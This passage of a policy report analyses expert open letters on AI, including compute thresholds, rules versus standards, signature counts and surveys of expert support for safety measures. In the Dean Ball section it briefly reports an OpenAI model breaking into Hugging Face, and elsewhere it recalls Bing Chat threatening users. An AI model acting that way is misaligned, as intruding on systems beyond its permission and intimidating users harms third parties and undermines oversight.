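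4. People can fix problems as they appear. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright where to set the flaps.

Cochrane concludes that governments should wait and react. He had been arguing with Daron Acemoglu about this since 2024. In the conclusion of an earlier essay, reprinted in *AI, Society, and Democracy*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he quotes Acemoglu's warning that disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Both are about equally uncertain about those consequences, but Cochrane infers that people should not intervene, while Acemoglu infers that they urgently need to pay attention to what is coming.

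The aviation example helps Cochrane's case less than it seems to. The history he cites led to a system of prior permission, in which manufacturers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new airliner. Aviation also became safer because investigators could learn from each crash, which works when accidents are frequent enough to study and small enough for society to survive. Step 3 has exceptions too. When his host, Ryan Bourne, mentioned the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines, Cochrane called them a great example, though he could think of few others.

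Bourne also noted that at least two signatories want developers to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Cochrane replied that chatbots are a means of communication, so the regulator would soon test them with questions such as who won the 2020 election, and approval would become censorship. This is a serious objection to licensing, but *We Must Act Now* doesn't mention licensing. Within weeks of the launch, two critics were discussing the statement in terms of policies that most of its signatories had never endorsed, as Noah Smith had predicted.

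Employment statistics give some support to both Cochrane and Brynjolfsson. In July 2026 The Decoder reported that no study had yet shown a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. It also cited a Federal Reserve study that found about 500,000 fewer US programming jobs than expected over three years, although the researchers warned against reading that as a count of lost positions. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They estimated that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

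Anton Korinek replies that better statistics may come too late. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement he said that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation", because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt. Suppose a government needs four years after the first clear evidence of a problem to get a programme working. That delay does little harm if the problem takes twenty years to reach its full size, but if it takes three, the programme starts a year after the problem has reached its full size. Cochrane expects productivity to rise slowly and people to adapt along the way, so he and Korinek disagree mainly about speed.

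Korinek's argument supports building institutions early, but not steering AI in any particular direction. An unemployment office that can pay claims quickly is useful whether AI replaces workers or helps them. The case for steering also depends on Acemoglu's claim that the industry is heading the wrong way, and perhaps on the technology scholar David Collingridge's 1980 observation that a technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to foresee, but hard to change once they are obvious.

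### McAfee's rewritten statement

Andrew McAfee, who edited the economists' statement instead of signing it, kept the part of Korinek's argument about preparing and removed the part about steering. His version has 82 words, six fewer than the original. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he says he copied the first paragraph unchanged, but he changed its verb.

| Point | *We Must Act Now* | McAfee's version |
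|---|---|---|
| AI's power in ten years | "may become" radically greater | "is likely to become" radically greater |
| Comparison with the past | Could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did | "Like previous world-changing technologies" |
| Speed | "a vastly shorter time frame" | Benefits and shocks "might come quickly" |
| Good and bad effects | Risks first, including lost jobs, then living standards; both "could" happen | Living standards first, then "risks, harms, and disruptions"; both "will" happen |
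| Who must act, and when | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders, now | The same people, now |
| What to understand | The economics of transformative AI | The same |
| What to build | "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" | "capabilities" |
| What to build it for | To "steer AI" so that it complements humans | To "respond quickly and effectively" to AI's challenges |

McAfee is more confident than the signatories that AI will become powerful, and he says flatly that it will do harm. He disagrees with them almost entirely in the last two rows. He objects to what he calls upstream governance, in which officials write rules before they know a technology's effects. He argues that the effects may be small, that existing institutions may cope with them, or that the new rules may be bad ideas. He also thinks economists weaken public support for technological progress when they list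 its dangers first.

McAfee's text is still as general as the one he rejects. "Capabilities" could mean better statistics, retraining schemes or emergency powers to shut down a data centre, and he would presumably refuse the last. He also isn't really asking anybody to wait, since he keeps the words "must act now". One of his readers doubted that the United States could realistically respond quickly, because Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in well over a decade. If the reader is right, McAfee's plan depends on an ability to react that the government doesn't have, though the same weakness would make the government a poor choice to steer.

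### Something must be done

Other critics accept that something may be needed but fear what politicians will do with a demand for unspecified action. The economist Brad DeLong, reposting the article by Smith, compared the statement to a syllogism from the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, and the economist David Henderson opened his own comment with the same joke: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because what must be done may not be what has been proposed. Experts who sign a general call supply only the first premise, so anyone with a bill ready can present it as the something that must be done.

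*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, an essay written on the day of the statement's release, lists some of the bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, and Representative Greg Casar wanted a tax on tokens. The Trump administration had issued an executive order on AI and then placed an export ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which some of the statement's signatories considered rash or arbitrary. The essayist expects politicians to overlook the statement's careful verbs and its call for understanding, and to notice only that the matter is urgent. He also cites the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which helped large companies gain market share even though lawmakers knew the technology well by then. He therefore expects them to do worse with a technology nobody understands.

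The politicians on this list evidently needed no encouragement from economists, and nobody has shown that the statement helped any of their bills. Still, the essay identifies a real problem with general wording. A legislator who opposes a token tax can't use *We Must Act Now* against it, because a token tax is an incentive, and the signatories asked for incentives. A statement that named a better measure would at least give her an alternative. The argument is therefore stronger against general calls than in favour of waiting, and the essayist would welcome a later letter based on firmer findings.

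### Evidence first

A more moderate group wants governments to act now mainly to learn more. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed a middle way between strong regulation and none in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in September 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks in question should meet a high standard. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A chatbot adds little if it repeats a recipe anyone can find online, but it may add a great deal if it corrects a would-be poisoner's mistakes.

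Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones:

1. a taxonomy of the ways in which AI could do harm
2. research on the marginal risk of each
3. a taxonomy of possible policies
4. a blueprint that matches policies to conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm

Such a blueprint would resemble the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues proposed, with governments in place of companies.

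Many of the same researchers have since made more specific requests. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm after release. They also want a legal safe harbour for outsiders who test models in good faith, a request specific enough that a legislator's staff could start drafting it now. Companies' terms of service often forbid people to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards risks losing her account or being sued.

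The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, goes furthest in separating evidence from policy. Its 2025 edition had 96 expert contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries and three international bodies, and made no policy recommendations. It distinguishes harms that AI already causes, such as scams and fake intimate images, from those for which the evidence is partial, such as attacks with AI-designed pathogens or loss of control. It also describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. Bengio had signed the pause letter and helped to write a long list of measures, so he evidently doesn't think experts should avoid advocacy. He keeps his advocacy in other documents, so officials who dislike his policies can still use the report.

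In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others come without warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch.

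Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because process regulation produces evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully enacted one, a national AI safety institute.

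This also partly answers Cochrane, who asked what market failure was holding back research on AI. When a company knows more about its product's dangers than its customers do, and has reason to keep quiet, that is a textbook market failure. It justifies making developers report incidents, but not steering AI towards some jobs and away from others.

They also call the four milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. A database called the AI Risk Repository had arguably met the first one before Bommasani and colleagues wrote it down. The criticism is fair, but the critics' own list is vague in places too. They propose that developers report "substantial" incidents "in a timely manner", and somebody would have to decide what both phrases mean.

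A harsher criticism concerns motive. The newsletter Transformer said in 2024 that many people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks and opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues quote three appeals for more evidence without attribution and ask the reader to guess who made them. The sources are a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047. They add that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 proposal had industry ties that it did not disclose. Readers should have been told about these ties, but an argument can still be correct even if tobacco companies once misused it. The two groups want many of the same things, including disclosure, testing and incident reports. They differ most over how much governments should require while the evidence is still limited.

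### What "more powerful than GPT-4" covers now

People who favour waiting also argue that a policy designed for today's technology will not fit tomorrow's. The March 2023 pause letter is a convenient test because it called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4".

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its published tables give these values:

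| Model | Date | Score | Points above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 24.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 41.2 |

When it was written, the phrase described systems that no company had released. By late 2026 it covers products that people have used for nearly two years, and the gap between GPT-4 and o1 is less than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who revived the pause with the same wording would be asking companies to stop training models much weaker than those already on sale.

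The drafters wanted a pause of at least six months and had no reason to choose words that would last until 2026, so it would be unfair to call this bad drafting. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" also went out of date mostly because the laboratories didn't pause. If they had, GPT-4 would still be near the frontier, and the phrase would still describe models that did not exist.

But a pause would not have settled how to measure power. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring it by the computation used in training. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, and DeepSeek-R1's, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ by Scher and colleagues' estimate. DeepSeek-R1 competes with o1 on reasoning problems, so it is more powerful than GPT-4 when measured by capability, even though its training used an estimated one-fifth as much computation.

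### Why computing thresholds drift

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count operations, because a developer can work out the number before training begins. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10²⁵. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

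Whatever the evidence for them, the numbers would not have stayed right for long. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, written for the May 2024 summit, urged governments to treat every model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more as high-risk. In its main text, it warns that governments must periodically lower the threshold as methods and hardware improve, but in a note at the top, it recommends raising the threshold once models of that size prove safe.

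A calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at the size of the largest training run at the time, and the largest run then grows fourfold each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after the law | Operations in the largest run | Operations needed to match the first model |
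|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, a developer can train a model as capable as the one that first worried lawmakers with a twenty-seventh of the threshold computation, so the law misses it. But the law does cover models trained with only a sixty-fourth of the computation used for the largest. A government should raise the threshold if it wants to watch the frontier and lower it if it wants to contain a fixed danger. If the drafters don't say which they want, the people who revise the threshold won't know which way to move it.

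The harm an outdated threshold does depends on what the rule requires above it. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules because the worst result is that a company fills in forms unnecessarily. The Centre for Future Generations wanted to ban developers from releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations for others to download and run. That ban would have covered Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and released two months after the summit. If the threshold had been badly placed, the ban would have kept a harmless model from everyone who wanted to use it.

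President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed, so the American reporting threshold ended because of an election before it had time to become obsolete. California put the same figure of 10²⁶ into a state law on advanced models that took effect in January 2026. In the European Union, a general-purpose model that meets the 10²⁵ threshold is still presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must test it and report serious incidents. The developer may try to rebut the presumption.

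### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asks when it is worth working out the content of a law in advance. A rule has its content before anybody acts, as a speed limit does, while a standard gets its content afterwards, such as when a judge decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to create because somebody has to study the problem first, but standards take more work to use because drivers must guess what is reasonable and judges must examine each case.

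Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 10 + 4*n*. These are equal at *n* = 30, so the rule is cheaper only for more than 30 cases.

| Cases | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 90 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 60 | 160 | 250 |

If the rule is obsolete after 20 cases, the standard is less expensive, at 90 compared with 120 for the rule. If lawmakers redraft the rule every 20 cases, they will have spent 360 by the sixtieth case, while the standard still costs 250. In *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi build obsolescence and the volume of litigation into a formal model of how specific laws should be.

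The number of cases a rule covers matters a lot for AI. Only a few companies train frontier models. If a regulator sees twelve such models a year, a rule with these costs has to last two and a half years to break even, and the scores above suggest how much can change in that time. A rule about software that screens job applicants might apply thousands of times in its first month, so it would be worth drafting carefully even if it lasted only a year.

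The calculation leaves out Kaplow's other main point, that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires, while those who face a standard may guess wrongly and cause harm. If wrong guesses under the standard add a cost of 2 per case, the rule becomes cheaper after 18 cases. Even if it is obsolete after 20, it will have cost 120 in total, compared with 130 for the standard. Where a wrong guess could be catastrophic, a crude but clear number may be better than a wise principle that developers don't understand, even if the number soon needs replacing.

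A standard also assumes that there will be a judge, and an expert statement has none.

### Review dates, triggers and expiry clauses

Drafters who want a definite rule can limit the harm from it going out of date by stating when it will be reviewed. The Centre for Future Generations called for its threshold to be revised periodically but did not say who should do it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. A commission can act faster than a legislature, but companies can more easily lobby it quietly.

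A trigger makes a measure start or stop when something happens. It could give Cochrane and Korinek some common ground, since a government would prepare now and act only on evidence. For example, a hypothetical scheme to top up the pay of displaced young workers could start if young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell to 30 per cent below that of their peers for two quarters in a row. McAfee might accept it, because nobody would be steering anything. But employment figures arrive months late, so the threshold should be set below the level of harm people are prepared to accept. A trigger based on harm is useless for a disaster like Challenger's, so drafters would have to tie it to what models can do in tests, which can also go out of date.

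An expiry clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. This means that supporters need a majority to keep the law, where otherwise opponents would need one to repeal it. If a parliament is too divided to pass anything on AI, a law with an expiry date lapses even if people still need it, while a law without one stays in force even if it is outdated. Drafters who worry more about obsolete rules should prefer expiry. Those who worry more about a gap in protection should ask for a review that leaves the rule in force until lawmakers change it. The ban on superintelligence has conditions for lifting it instead of an expiry date, so it would stay in force during a deadlock over whether the science meets them.

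Signatures go out of date too. The Future of Life Institute still counts everyone who signed the pause letter, and McAfee wonders how many of the early signatories now think a pause would have been a good idea. Organisers could ask signatories to confirm their names after two years and remove those who don't reply.

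## What naming a policy costs in signatures and credibility

Hendrycks kept his statement to one sentence, and Mowshowitz praised the employees of AI companies for writing about pacing AI development rather than pausing it. Both assume that fewer people will sign a more specific statement. Many scientists also worry that experts who recommend a policy will lose some of the public's trust. There is some evidence on both claims.

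The table compares eight statements on advanced AI. One is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies. According to a summary on the website AI for Less Suffering, its signatories wanted four commitments from the companies: no agreements that stop staff from criticising a company over risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture that permits open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed.

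The last column gives this report's own scores for the six elements of specificity, because none of the organisers scored their texts. Another reader could reasonably score most rows a point higher or lower.

| Statement | Date | Who could sign | Names | Elements settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause letter | March 2023 | Anyone | 31,810 | 4: actor, action, object, date |
| *Statement on AI Risk* | May 2023 | Experts and public figures | Over 350 at release, over 500 by October 2023 | 0 |
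| *Managing AI Risks* | October 2023 | Its co-authors | 24 | 5: all but the exact trigger |
| *A Right to Warn* | June 2024 | Current and former employees of AI companies | 13, six of them anonymous | 4: actor, action, object, trigger |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Invited public figures and organisations | Over 200 people at launch | 3: actor, action, date |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Anyone | 134,015 | 3: action, object, ending |
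| *We Must Act Now* | July 2026 | Mainly economists and AI researchers | Over 200 at launch, nearly 2,000 two days later | 2: actor, date |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies | 1,324 | 3: actor, action, object |

The pause letter settles four elements and has about sixty times as many names as the *Statement on AI Risk*, which settles none and had "more than 500" by TIME's count. Hardly anybody believes that detail attracts signatures, and the table's third column mostly explains the difference.

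### Why the counts mislead

Anyone with an internet connection could sign the pause letter. The signatories of The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) describe themselves as AI leaders, Nobel prize winners, and former presidents and prime ministers. There are fewer than 30,000 such people, so even a mildly worded statement couldn't collect that many signatures from them. Signatories aren't always individuals, either. Microsoft organised a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run), and Willison reports that its 235 signatories are companies. Nvidia therefore counts as one signature on that letter, the same as a student on the pause letter.

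It therefore makes more sense to ask what share of the people who could sign did so. Few organisers know, but Andrew Trask tried to work it out for *Pacing the Frontier* by dividing the number of signatures from each company by the number of its employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprints Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
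|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About one and a half times as many people signed from Anthropic as from OpenAI, but Anthropic employees were three times as likely to sign. These rates are based on rough employee counts, and they don't measure agreement alone. For example, Anthropic employees could see that their chief executive had signed. Nearly a quarter of the people on the launch-day list that akrolsmir copied signed anonymously, which suggests that many employees thought signing publicly carried some risk.

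Publicity can multiply a statement's signatures without any change in its text. The list of signatories for *We Must Act Now* grew almost tenfold in the two days before Axios reported on it. Prince Harry supported the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Bloomberg named him before Hinton in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Mowshowitz counted 32,214 names soon after the statement's launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000.

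The current total is harder to establish. In late July 2026, the website for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. About a week later, the institute reported 134,015 on its main site. A late surge, another merged petition or an error could explain the gap, but a journalist could have cited either number in good faith.

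Organisers cannot always verify every name on a long list. In March 2023 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told reporters that his staff had verified all the top signatories of the pause letter but lacked the capacity to check the whole list (Carrier Management, 2023).

Comparing letters from one organiser removes some of these differences. The counts in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* include four older texts on AI:

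| Text and year | What signatories did | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, 2015 | Endorsed research to make AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| Autonomous weapons letter, 2016 | Called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | 34,378 |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Endorsed 23 principles for AI research and policy | 5,720 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Promised not to help develop or use such weapons | 5,218 |

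The call for a ban has six times as many signatures as the principles, most of which are very general. So a letter can name a policy and still attract many signatories. The two texts on weapons are a more telling comparison because they concern the same technology. Signatories of the 2016 text asked governments to act, while signatories of the 2018 pledge bound themselves. The pledge has less than a sixth as many names. It may have attracted less attention, but it's also easier to sign a demand that others act than a promise about one's own work.

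### What the heads of the laboratories signed

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, but none of them signed the pause letter. Altman's name and Bill Gates's appeared near the top of an early list of the letter's signatories, which made it look as if Altman was calling on his own company to stop training its next model. OpenAI denied it, and Aguirre told Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them. Two days after the letter's release, Fortune (2023) found nobody from OpenAI on the list.

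Altman's decision not to sign the pause letter is the best-known evidence that naming a policy drives away important people. Fortune reported his complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", which on its face is a request for more detail. But two months later he signed a 22-word statement with no detail, so he probably objected less to how precisely the letter described a pause than to the pause itself.

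Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, signed both texts. His company was best known for image generation and wasn't training models as powerful as GPT-4, so the pause would have had little effect on it and might have let it catch up. Mostaque may have been sincere, and he said it was time to put commercial priorities aside, but the pause would still have held back his rivals.

It is also hard to tell whether a missing signature reflects an objection to the policy. Hinton signed the sentence about extinction but not the pause letter. When the pause letter came out in March 2023, he still worked at Google, and according to Fortune he was holding back from criticising any company while he did. He left before the extinction statement came out.

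Later statements fit the view that executives consider the burden a text would place on them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would stop what several companies say they are building. The launch announcement by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists a retired admiral, an adviser to the Pope and two evangelical leaders among the notable signatories, but no head of a leading laboratory. *Pacing the Frontier* specifies just as many elements, but its request is addressed to the US government and it would not slow anyone down today. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

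Executives also signed *We Must Act Now*, which specifies fewer elements of a policy and requires nothing of them. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the signatories.

### Dean Ball's three answers

Comparing one person's reactions to several texts avoids the problem that different lists draw on different people. Dean Ball gave his opinion of three wordings, one of them hypothetical:

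| Wording | Elements settled | Ball's response |
|---|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | 2: action, object | Would have stayed silent |
| Don't build it until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | 3: action, object, ending | Attacked it in public |
| Develop the tools to pace AI development in case people need them | 3: actor, action, object | Signed |

Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier* but attacked the conditional ban. He had objected that nobody could say how a conditional ban would work, and *Pacing the Frontier* is a request to find out how a slowdown would work. Both requests are longer than the permanent ban, so if he objected to detail as such, he should have liked the permanent ban best and treated the other two alike. Mowshowitz quotes Ball's explanation for signing, which was that he didn't know whether it would ever be necessary to slow down, but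 that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it" and it would be negligent not to have one.

His circumstances had also changed. In October 2025 he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures. An OpenAI model had just broken into Hugging Face, and his employer supported the statement. He might have signed a different text, or declined this one, had it appeared nine months earlier.

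Stuart Russell signed the text that Ball attacked, but he read it differently. In comments that Hardin published, Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition". Ball read the sentence containing that word as implying a worldwide authority. Two experts can therefore make opposite choices about a statement while disagreeing less than those choices suggest.

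### How much each clause costs

Drafters who keep their texts short are often worried that each added clause will lose signatures. Suppose 90 per cent of experts accept any given clause, and an expert signs only if she accepts all of them. The number who sign then depends on whether the same people object to every clause.

| How objections fall | Five clauses | Twelve clauses |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth of experts objects to every clause | 90% sign | 90% sign |
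| Each expert's objections are independent | 59% sign | 28% sign |
| Objections overlap as little as possible | 50% sign | Nobody signs |

In the last row, a different tenth of the experts objects to each clause, until none are left to sign. A drafter who knows only that 90 per cent of experts support each clause can't tell which row applies to her text, and for a long text the difference between rows is enormous.

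Two surveys of AI experts give some idea. Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading laboratories should do. Fifty-one replied. On average they agreed with all 50 statements, and 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat with each of these five:

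- assess the risks of a model before releasing it
- test it for dangerous capabilities
- let outsiders audit it
- restrict how people may use it
- hire people to attack it and find its weaknesses

If all 51 respondents answered these questions, 98 per cent means that 50 agreed with each measure and one did not. Even if a different person objected to each of the five measures, 46 of the 51, or 90 per cent, would still accept the whole list. A drafter could therefore name all five and lose very few signatures.

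Few measures have such broad support. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts said whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and discrimination. Each expert then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues singled out eight that did well on both questions.

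| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reports of safety incidents and security threats | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside checks on how companies test their models | 63–83% |
| Company structures focused on risk, such as a chief risk officer | 59–79% |
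| Limits set by a third party that halt development | 51–78% |
| Filters on what users type and what models produce | 51–84% |

The share of experts who would accept a statement recommending all eight measures depends on how much their objections overlap. If the objections were independent, between 2 per cent (multiplying the lowest figures) and 22 per cent (multiplying the highest) would accept everything. If the same people objected each time, between 51 and 75 per cent would. The percentages for single measures don't show which assumption is right, but someone with the individual answers could check by counting the experts who agreed with all eight.

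For now, the better guess is that objections overlap, since a person who distrusts outside auditors will probably reject outside checks on testing too. The MIT interviews also showed that people sometimes sign despite an objection.

The share of experts who accept a whole text can't exceed the share who accept its least popular clause, however their objections overlap. If seven measures each have 85 per cent support and an eighth has 51 per cent, at most 51 per cent of experts can accept them all, so the drafter would do better to cut the unpopular measure than to cut three of the others. In this survey, the measure most like a pause, a limit that halts development, has one of the two lowest minimums. Counting clauses, as Hendrycks did when he spoke of a menu of 30 interventions, draws attention away from the clause that loses the most support.

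In their ratings, the experts accepted many more measures than they chose for their lists of ten. More than a third left out even the most popular choice, outside audits. Uuk and colleagues set the threshold for their eight measures at 40 per cent, only slightly above the 37 per cent that any measure would receive if experts picked ten of the 27 at random. A list that every signatory must find acceptable can therefore be long, but almost no one will think it is the best list, and critics can always find a signatory who would have preferred another.

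Safety cases, which Bengio and colleagues put near the centre of their plan, did relatively badly on both questions, and 7 per cent of the experts thought them not yet technically feasible. This may be partly because the experts were rating something else. The published table gives sharing safety cases the same description as transparent governance structures, with no mention of evidence that a system is safe, and the experts may have seen that description.

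The survey makes agreement look easier than it is. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. People dispute those assumptions once a bill exists. Uuk and colleagues also warn that someone may expect a measure to work but oppose its adoption because of its cost. Only 76 of the 303 people they approached finished the survey, and another 29 gave up partway. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those approached but 8 per cent of those who finished. Three of the six researchers, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for several of these measures.

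### The economists who named a tax

Economists have produced a statement that was both detailed and widely signed. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal published the *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*, organised by the Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group. The first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates and all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve. More than 3,500 American economists eventually signed.

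They were far more specific than the signatories of *We Must Act Now*. They wanted the United States to tax carbon emissions and raise the tax every year until the country met its emissions goals. The tax would replace less efficient regulations. A charge on imports would protect American firms from competitors in countries without such a tax, and the government would return all the revenue to citizens in equal payments.

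That settles at least four of the six elements, including an unusually clear rule for revision. But the statement omits the tax's starting rate, which any bill would need. Economists largely agreed on the design of the tax but not on the rate, and leaving the rate out meant that one who wanted 20 dollars a tonne and one who wanted 100 could both sign.

Economists had a shared theory behind the carbon tax. Since Arthur Pigou's work in 1920, most have accepted that a tax is a cheap way to reduce harm that people cause to others without paying for it. Carbon taxes were disputed mainly outside the profession. Economists have no comparable theory of what to do about AI and jobs. Ben Bernanke signed a statement naming a tax in 2019 and one asking for unspecified guardrails in 2026, and the change probably has more to do with what economists know about each problem than with their courage.

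Congress never adopted the plan. In the same month as the statement, House members introduced a bill for a carbon fee with equal payments to households, but it never got a floor vote. When Congress did pass a large climate law in 2022, it relied mainly on tax credits and other subsidies. Janet Yellen, who had signed the statement, was Treasury secretary at the time. The economists' agreement did not make a carbon tax popular with voters, and subsidies have the political advantage of not charging anyone directly.

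### Whether advocacy costs experts their credibility

An expert who is willing to sign a detailed recommendation may still worry that people will trust her less for it. John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this happens in climate science in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him, chosen at random.

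| Wilson's post | His credibility |
|---|---|
| Reported a recent finding | High |
| Described the risks of climate change | High |
| Set out arguments for and against several policies | High |
| Urged people to act, without naming a policy | High |
| Called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants | High |
| Called for more nuclear power plants | Lower |

Of the two specific policies in the experiment, limits on coal and nuclear power, only nuclear power hurt Wilson's credibility, so readers didn't punish him simply for naming a measure. Perhaps they were surprised that a climate scientist wanted nuclear power rather than limits on coal, or they disliked nuclear power, or they thought it lay outside his expertise. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Which post people read made no significant difference to how much they trusted climate scientists as a group.

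Only about 200 people saw each of the six posts, so a small loss of trust could have gone undetected. Each reader also saw only one post, with nobody arguing against it. Outside the experiment, a scientist who calls for limits on coal will soon be called an activist by a senator, and the experiment doesn't show how that would affect her credibility.

Supporting a candidate seems to be a different matter. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a later experiment, Floyd Zhang told some Americans about the endorsement. He reports in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023) that this greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and made them request its articles about vaccines less often. Trust among Biden supporters hardly rose. A call for safety tests need not take a party's side as an endorsement does, but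 a policy can also become associated with a party. Experts who ask for an AI measure that one party has already adopted therefore run some of the same risk.

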